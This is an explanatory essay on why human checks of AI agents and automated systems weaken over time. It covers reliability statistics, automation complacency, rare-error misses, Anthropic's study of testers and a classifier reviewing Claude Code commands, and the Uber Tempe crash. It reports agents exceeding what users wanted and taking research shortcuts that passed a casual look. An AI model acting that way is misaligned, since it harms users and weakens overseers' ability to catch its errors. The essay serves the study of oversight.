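The refund shop reduced its reviews gradually, which looks more cautious than stopping them, but the first cut alone multiplied the harm rate by five and a half. If clerks read a randomly chosen fraction f of the refunds and catch a fraction c of the errors they read, the harm rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by (1 − f × c). With the same AI and the same 90 percent catch rate, 0.10 tasks in every 1,000 end in harm under full review. The figure rises to 0.55 when clerks read half the refunds, 0.82 when they read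 one in five, and 0.98 when they read one in fifty, so all the later cuts together did not double it again. Yet the shop approved the first cut based on five months in which clerks had read every refund.

### When one task is not like the next

The arithmetic so far assumes that every task carries the same risk, failures are independent and somebody notices them. Long-running AI systems rarely meet these conditions.

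The clearest case is an update to the underlying model, which strictly sets n back to zero because a different system completed the clean tasks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about ordinary bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it might be, and they saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time. Waymo pools the mileage from all its software releases because splitting it would leave too few miles for each. Pooling is sensible for measuring the service's effect so far but poor for judging the next release, which Waymo assesses separately.

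Some of an old record can still count as evidence after a change if there is good reason to think the change made nothing worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new setting. The assessor starts out 80 percent confident in the vehicle and 90 percent confident that the move does not make it less safe. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, conservative confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9 percent. More old evidence beyond that adds almost nothing, and the limit depends on the assessor's starting assumptions.

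A clean record may not predict how an agent will perform with new users or new tasks, even when the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can perform very differently at two sites. Testing a fleet only in summer doesn't show how it will drive in winter. Fraudsters are a harder problem because they search for inputs on which the agent fails. The refund shop's agent could serve honest customers for a year without receiving the wording that a thief would eventually find to exploit it.

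Errors with a common cause reduce the effective number of trials. If 10,000 refunds came in 200 batches of nearly identical requests, the shop has tested its agent on closer to 200 cases, and the bound is 1.5 percent instead of 0.03 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does not assume that tests are independent, and finds that restoring confidence takes more additional testing after consecutive failures than after the same number of scattered ones.

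Common causes also make layered checks less reliable than simple multiplication suggests. Two reviewers who each catch 90 percent of errors would together catch 99 percent if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because an input that defeats one version is often hard for the others too. A second AI model that checks the first may well share its weaknesses.

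A clean record can also omit harm that nobody noticed. If the shop learns of only one bad refund in five, its true upper bound is five times the calculated one. The share could easily be that low, since customers complain about being paid too little but seldom about being paid too much. Definitions can also exclude events. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even when someone alleges that the vehicle contributed. The exclusion is reasonable because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too, but the count may miss some crashes to which Waymo's vehicles contributed.

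The 3/n bound doesn't account for the size of a loss. After 10,000 clean tasks, if the worst possible failure costs $10, the bound on the expected loss is 0.3 cents per task. If it costs $10 million, the bound is $3,000 per task, and the clean record provides almost no reassurance. Aviation has faced this problem for decades. Its usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which would take three billion clean hours to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini defend the target as reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

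### The case for learning from success

Used alone, the rule of three is too harsh because it gives the same result for a carefully tested system and a hastily assembled one if both have run without failure for the same time. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can start with a prior, a degree of belief based on earlier evidence, and update it as the clean record grows.

Strigini (2025) presented a simple example to a workshop, in which 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights and the other 10 percent are terrible, with one accident in 100. Before a new model has flown, a passenger faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is terrible. A terrible model has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 flights without an accident, so by Bayes' rule, the probability that a new model is terrible falls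 from 10 percent to about 4 percent after 100 clean flights. After 1,000 clean flights, it is about one in 200,000.

If the bad models instead crash once in 10,000 flights, which is still appalling for an airliner, 1,000 clean flights lower the probability that this one is bad only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. A clean record can quickly rule out a disastrous system, but it is weak evidence against a mediocre one. For most AI deployments that have already passed some testing, a mediocre system is the more realistic worry.

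Littlewood and Strigini modeled an observer who knows nothing about a system beforehand and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a clean year, there is an even chance of another clean year. After 19 clean months, the observer can be 95 percent confident of only one more. A similar formula applies to development methods. If a company's last ten model updates all went well and it knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next will go well is 11/12.

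Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A hospital that treats the cautious bound of 3/n as the actual failure rate of a new technique might keep using an older one that is known to be worse. Their argument is right about decisions between two options, but it is weaker when nobody can say where the prior came from.

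### Extending use in steps

A full prior is hard to defend because it assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped develop an alternative, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

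Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, used this method to decide how fast a fleet of self-driving vehicles may grow. In the simplest version, the assessor gives one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The worst case is then a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. From this they calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that the clean record supports. For 95 percent confidence in no accident, the horizon depends heavily on the starting belief:

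| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further operation supported, as a multiple of clean operation so far |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |

A team that starts out 92 percent sure can run a fixed fleet for two clean months and then be confident about the next ten, but a team that starts at 50 percent needs five clean months to justify one more.

Use can then grow in stages. In one of their examples, the assessor is 80 percent confident before the first road test and wants a 90 percent chance of no accident, which allows up to three times as much driving as the cars have already done safely. One test car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no accidents, those 13 car-months support another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars. Aircraft certification already works somewhat like this, according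 to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Test flights can't establish that an aircraft model will be safe for its whole life, but they may be enough to support a small fleet's first six months. If that fleet has a clean record, it supports a larger fleet for the next six.

The horizon is measured in vehicle-months, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. With a multiple of five, a clean year supports five more years for a constant fleet but only about a year and a half for one that grows steadily. An AI agent's workload can grow much faster than a car factory's output. If the refund agent has completed 10,000 clean tasks, the same multiple supports 50,000 more, which is 50 days of work at the current rate. If the shop's parent company rolled the agent out to ten times as many customers overnight, the agent would complete those tasks in 5 days.

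These results depend heavily on what the assessor believes at the start, and the gains are fragile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduced the RAND figure of 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor already 90 percent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. But in a scenario with 43 deaths, the same method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as standard methods. Prior confidence can come from simulation or from verifying a car's safety systems, and it can be badly mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as warnings about assessments made before operation.

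Bishop and colleagues also assume that the system and its use stay the same, that accidents on different trips are close to independent, and that past trips are representative of future ones. A single accident removes the confidence, because it disproves the belief that the system had no dangerous fault. They think the method could cover the whole life of a self-driving crane in a factory, but only the early months of a self-driving car sold to the public, because the car's software changes often and is too complex to be faultless. They outline a version for systems with a very small failure rate instead of none, but it needs new evidence from outside the record as operation grows. A general-purpose AI agent is more like the car, while an agent that can only issue refunds below $50 through one fixed procedure is closer to the crane.

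Extending use in steps, as Bishop and colleagues propose, differs from drift, although both make small changes after periods of success. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further use each period of success supports before they take the next step, and their steps add vehicles without changing the vehicle or its safety systems. The refund shop's steps removed part of the safety system. Even a perfect calculation from the shop's first five months would have applied only while a clerk still read every one of the agent's refunds.

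## Why do people stop checking a system that is nearly always right?

A clerk who catches 90 percent of bad refunds in the first month may not catch 90 percent in the twelfth. In experiments, the share of errors that people catch depends on what else they are doing and how often errors occur. It tends to fall as errors become rarer, so a reviewer may get worse at catching an AI system's errors as the system improves.

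### Watching a machine that works

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely after finding it reliable. Aviation researchers were discussing it by the early 1980s, but *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

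For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected far fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one.

The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and a routine that was consistently mediocre counted as constant. People seem to stop watching when a machine's behavior gives them no reason to revise their opinion of it. Summaries often misreport this as people watching good machines less than bad ones.

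When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks like a way of rationing attention, since people with three tasks neglected the one a machine was already doing. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while doing other work is in a similar position. A clerk whose only task is to review refunds is better placed to catch errors, at least for the first half hour.

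*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review links complacency to automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on an imperfect decision aid and so overlook problems the aid missed or follow its bad advice. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias.

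### Looking for something rare

Even a reviewer with no other duties can miss errors because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

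The finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before saying that a target is present. Sensitivity did not reliably change when targets became rare, but the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. A reviewer who misses a rare error could probably recognize it, but wants more evidence than before to report it. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

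The true shift may be smaller, because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data and small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. The shift was also larger when people were told after each image whether they had been right, presumably because they learned to expect nothing after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers. Most people who check an AI's work get no such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the shift for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the bias reverses, and people start to count milder cases as examples of the thing that has become rare. For example, a clerk who never learns which refunds were bad might start to flag harmless ones.

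Some misses may come from inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 members of the public to search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. What looks like a stricter standard could therefore partly be a habitual "no" from someone thinking about something else.

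Error rates in AI deployments can be far below 10 percent, and the best evidence about very rare targets comes from a game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed players' searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted only 27 percent of them when they did appear. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

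If reviewers of AI output behaved like these players, a large improvement in the AI might barely reduce the number of errors that get through. When an AI errs once in 100 tasks and reviewers catch 92 percent of its errors, they miss 8 errors in every 10,000 tasks. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000 tasks but the catch rate falls to 27 percent, they still miss 7.3. The exact numbers would probably differ in an office, since checking a refund is not the same as scanning a picture of a suitcase. But a manager who measured the catch rate before the upgrade can't assume that it still applies.

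Breast cancer screening misses perhaps 20 to 30 percent of cancers, and Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that about half of those misses might occur because cancer is rare among the women screened. This estimate is extrapolated from an experiment, but it concerns trained people who know how much harm a miss can do.

Telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough, since stronger measures have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even after researchers made searchers wait before answering, used eye tracking to show them which areas they had not looked at, or split the display into two halves. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not remove this difference, and experiments with a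 second searcher gave mixed results. Becker and colleagues did raise detection by mixing known targets in among the real items, but the gain depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones.

### When a narrow escape feels like a success

Reviewers and their managers also learn from near misses, in which a check fails and could have led to serious harm but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge near misses to be successes and therefore feel safer after them. They distinguish this felt risk from the calculated risk, which may not have changed.

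*How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for managers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes an experiment in which participants operated an imaginary Mars rover. They had to decide whether to drive it when a severe storm was likely. Everyone knew that such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, but half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

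Driving on could be reasonable. A rover with a true 40 percent risk of failure in each storm would survive three in a row only about one time in five, so someone who knew of three safe crossings could fairly suspect that the official figure was too high. But a few storms are far too few to settle the question, and the gap between the groups was very large. NASA's engineers faced a similar situation in 1985, when they kept finding damaged O-rings after flights that had ended safely.

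Related experiments on outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision more favorably when it happens to turn out well, have mostly replicated. The original 1988 demonstration used only 20 people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 and again found that people judged identical medical decisions by their results. Lefgren et al. (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their starting lineup after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, although they learn almost the same thing about their team from either. A 2023 study confirmed this. The exception is *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, which did not reproduce an effect of luck on how ethical people thought a decision was. None of these studies repeated the near-miss experiments, so they support the general mechanism more than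 the size of the rover result.

How people describe a near miss seems to affect how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risk when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Seeing it as a disaster that almost occurred can have the opposite effect. Suppose a clerk at the refund shop stops the agent from paying a customer $9,000 twice. The shop can log this as proof that its reviews work or as a day when it nearly lost $9,000. The first description is accurate, but it makes the agent sound safer than the second does.

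### One dangerous command

The largest direct test of people checking an AI agent comes from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Its agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. For most of its history, it showed a permission prompt before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made an alternative called auto mode the default for many customers. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

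Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and an outside research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

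Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed (right-hand column). Adding a typical tester as a backup to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The commands that the classifier missed apparently looked harmless to people too, much as separate versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

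Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like complacency developing within a single sitting, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't explain most of the failure, because about 83 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it.

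The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which might have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. A senior engineer responsible for a live customer database would presumably do better than 13.6 percent, though we can't tell from the study how much better.

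Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells the product, auto mode lets customers run it for longer without interruption, and it published the study in the announcement of the new default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

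Older results from the company were worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused permission, so attentive people do catch such actions. The company wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review a few important commands much better than the testers reviewed a long stream of ordinary ones.

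Data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm across all use of either mode.

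### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate alone is a weak warning sign, because if 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent. A more useful comparison, also from Anthropic, is that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval. They are evidently willing to say no when they have something worth reading. But some of those rejections must reflect taste, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a dangerous plan.

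Many users no longer see some of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed anything that ran through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

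Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* includes a first-hand account of how this happens. The writer often could not tell what a command was for or why the agent had proposed it, soon found the constant approvals annoying, and began granting blanket permission for many common commands. The annoyance fits Rasmussen's model, in which people face steady pressure to reduce effort. Not understanding the commands is a separate problem. A prompt that the user doesn't understand was never much of a check, so dropping it loses less safety than the statistics suggest.

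### Neglect or better supervision?

Experienced Claude Code users manually approve the agent's actions less often than new users do, but they interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

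The company interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Its researchers give other possible explanations in a footnote: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's original settings pushed everyone to start with manual approval. The comparison also covers only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent several times a day and may have been unusually trusting from the start.

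In 32 percent of interruptions, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. People were mostly steering the work. A correction can prevent harm, but preventing harm was not among the common reasons the company lists. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even the experienced users left more than 90 percent of steps alone.

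Independent data also show users paying attention to the agent's work. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyzed coding sessions from real users and found that they interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns. Far more often, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected, which happened after about 46 percent of prompts. They objected about as often when they left all the coding to the agent.

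Whether that is good supervision depends on what the agent can do before the person objects. A programmer can throw away finished code they dislike, but objecting after the agent has deleted a database is too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents built on its models appeared irreversible, so watching and correcting may be reasonable for most actions. But experienced users are switching off approval for whole sessions, which removes the prompt for irreversible actions too.

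In the same study, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. The company's explanation is that nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. This is surely correct, but it doesn't establish that people have replaced step-by-step approval with an equally good check.

Fewer prompts could still mean better checking if the right ones remain. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a person reads only the commands that a classifier stops. In its earlier tests, Anthropic measured a classifier that missed 17 percent of unwanted actions and wrongly stopped 0.4 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, out of 10,000 commands, it would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. The person would read about 48 commands instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one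 in 1,000. The research on rare targets suggests that people are much better at spotting targets that appear this often. However, about two dangerous commands would never reach a human.

On balance, the February data show that experienced users have not lost interest. But the study counted interventions and did not measure how many dangers people missed, so it is poor evidence that those users would stop the one dangerous command.

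### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who pays full attention can still fail because their skill has faded. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious tissue on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied four centers in Poland that began using such software at the end of 2021. They looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

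Before they had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced and had a lot of skill to lose.

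The study was observational, however, so the patients, the workload or the choice of who received an unaided examination could have changed between the earlier and later periods. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to forget how to recognize an adenoma. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to point things out, and so searched less actively when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, and it might be easier to reverse. Either problem could harm patients through missed adenomas, but the data aren't enough to tell which one occurred.

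Checking an agent's work takes knowledge of how the work should be done. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished a task, and only a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Scientists learn where to look for such problems by doing the analyses by hand, so those who have only ever received finished results from an agent may miss them.

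Fading skill is especially troublesome when the human is the backup. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The person then has to judge the commands that the software blocked, perhaps after hours of judging nothing. The refund shop would have the same problem if its fraud filter failed and clerks who had been reading one refund in fifty suddenly had to read them all.

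### How a habit becomes a norm

One programmer's bad habit of clicking "approve" without reading becomes normal practice when the organization comes to assume it in its settings, targets and training.

Defaults are the quickest way for people to stop checking, because most people keep the settings they are given. Claude Code's users first weakened the old default themselves by granting standing permissions one at a time. Anthropic then cited their behavior, along with its own experiments, as a reason to replace the permission prompts. Someone who started using Claude Code in late August 2026 may never have formed the habit of reading commands, without ever deciding not to. Dekker describes the same pattern in maintenance schedules, where the official rule followed the practice.

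Unlike the refund shop, which cut its reviews and put nothing in their place, Anthropic substituted another check and measured it first. But it set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, whose checking had already drifted. Standards at NASA slipped in a similar way when reviewers compared new O-ring damage with old damage instead of with the original design. The average user is the right comparison for deciding whether most customers will be safer next month, but a careful reviewer or a fixed limit on harm would be better for deciding whether the arrangement is safe enough.

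Product settings can also make it unclear who is checking what. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. With Claude set to "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions without notifying the user. In one case it let the agent create an email draft. That action was fairly harmless, but a user who believes that every action needs their approval will misjudge how much checking happens. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, users who turned on automatic review had to accept it for every tool in the session, so they could not choose it for reading files but not for sending messages.

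In a company, one administrator can set the default for everyone. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic describes, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, another of those customers, adopted it because engineers tired of the prompts were bypassing the checks altogether. That is a good reason, and the change probably restored some protection for those engineers.

Output targets then make the new practice hard to give up. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25 percent more code changes, though keener programmers may be more likely to adopt it. Once a manager plans around that output, an engineer who goes back to reading every command looks slow. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight so that the results are ready for review by morning. This schedule only works if the agents don't have to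 stop and wait for someone's approval.

Less has been documented about how newcomers learn these habits. New employees presumably copy their colleagues, and if those colleagues approve everything within a second, a written instruction to review each action carefully will seem like a formality. Passi and Singh argue that the organization deploying an agent decides whether its reviewers have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They warn that a reviewer without these mainly serves to take the blame when something fails. If the refund shop told its clerks to read every refund carefully but also expected them to clear 400 an hour, they would have nine seconds for each, and new clerks would learn to work at that speed.

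## Have AI systems in public and commercial use failed this way?

Organizations drift over months, so evidence of drift has to come from real deployments rather than experiments, which can show one person approving a dangerous command. Three cases have enough of a public record to examine: an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, and outages at Amazon that employees linked to AI coding agents. Useful questions for each case are what the original check was, what replaced it, what success people cited to justify the change, which anomalies they already knew about, and what happened.

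An accident that follows a weakened check does not prove drift. The system may have had a design fault, or the check may have been inadequate from the start, so there was no stricter standard to drift from. Managers may also have knowingly accepted less safety to save money or time.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

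Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's path and labeled unusual events for the engineers. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It had installed a dashboard tablet that made labeling simpler, and it told investigators that one person could now do both jobs and that the change let it run more test cars.

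Uber did not give its safety record as a reason, and the record would have been weak support. Its cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every run was complete. Even if nobody had died on those runs, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate at about one per 190,000 miles, nearly 500 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Some runs also had two people aboard, so they were weak evidence about cars with one.

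Uber's cars also lost two Volvo safety systems whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo had equipped the XC90 with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They shut down because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

Uber's own software limited emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second, either to confirm that the hazard was real or to let the operator take over. Uber added this delay because false alarms would otherwise have caused violent maneuvers. The operator got no alert during that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

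The NTSB pieced together the last seconds from the car's data and its cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency and begins its one-second wait. |
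| 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The alarm sounds. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph. |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, with no consequence. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her more slowly.

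Uber could have noticed this habit, since a camera inside each car recorded the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

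Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the training course simulated them with motorized dummies. Uber was preparing its operators for a hazard its software could not anticipate, which made their attention more important.

Nobody was responsible for putting these facts together. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also expected to manage safety, despite having no experience in safety management, so the executive running the test program was also judging its risks. Arizona required no application for this kind of testing, and no state official had to approve the smaller crews.

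The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs and crossing outside a crosswalk, and the state's insufficient oversight.

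#### Was it drift?

A design fault explains why the car didn't stop by itself. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car braked more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact. But test software is expected to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. The fault alone doesn't explain why Uber had so little protection against an operator who stopped watching.

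The case for a deliberate trade-off is stronger. Uber openly described the move to one operator as an operational decision. It switched off Volvo's braking system for technical reasons, which it addressed after the crash by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but in a British research center's track test, the system also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

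Uber may still not have understood that removing the second person from the car would make testing less safe. That person's official task was to label data. The NTSB points out that they could also spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention, but these benefits were incidental to the job as Uber had defined it. A manager who compared the old job description with the tablet's features could honestly conclude that the tablet had replaced the second person. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and explicitly made the passenger a second monitor.

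The clearest signs of drift are in daily supervision. Uber had a phone ban, a camera and a disciplinary policy, but supervisors waited for complaints, and shifts that nobody watched generally ended safely. This resembles the drift of practice away from procedure that Snook described, except that there is little evidence that Uber ever supervised its operators closely. Uber's deliberate decision to expand testing probably weakened an already weak system of checks, with some drift in how people used the remaining checks.

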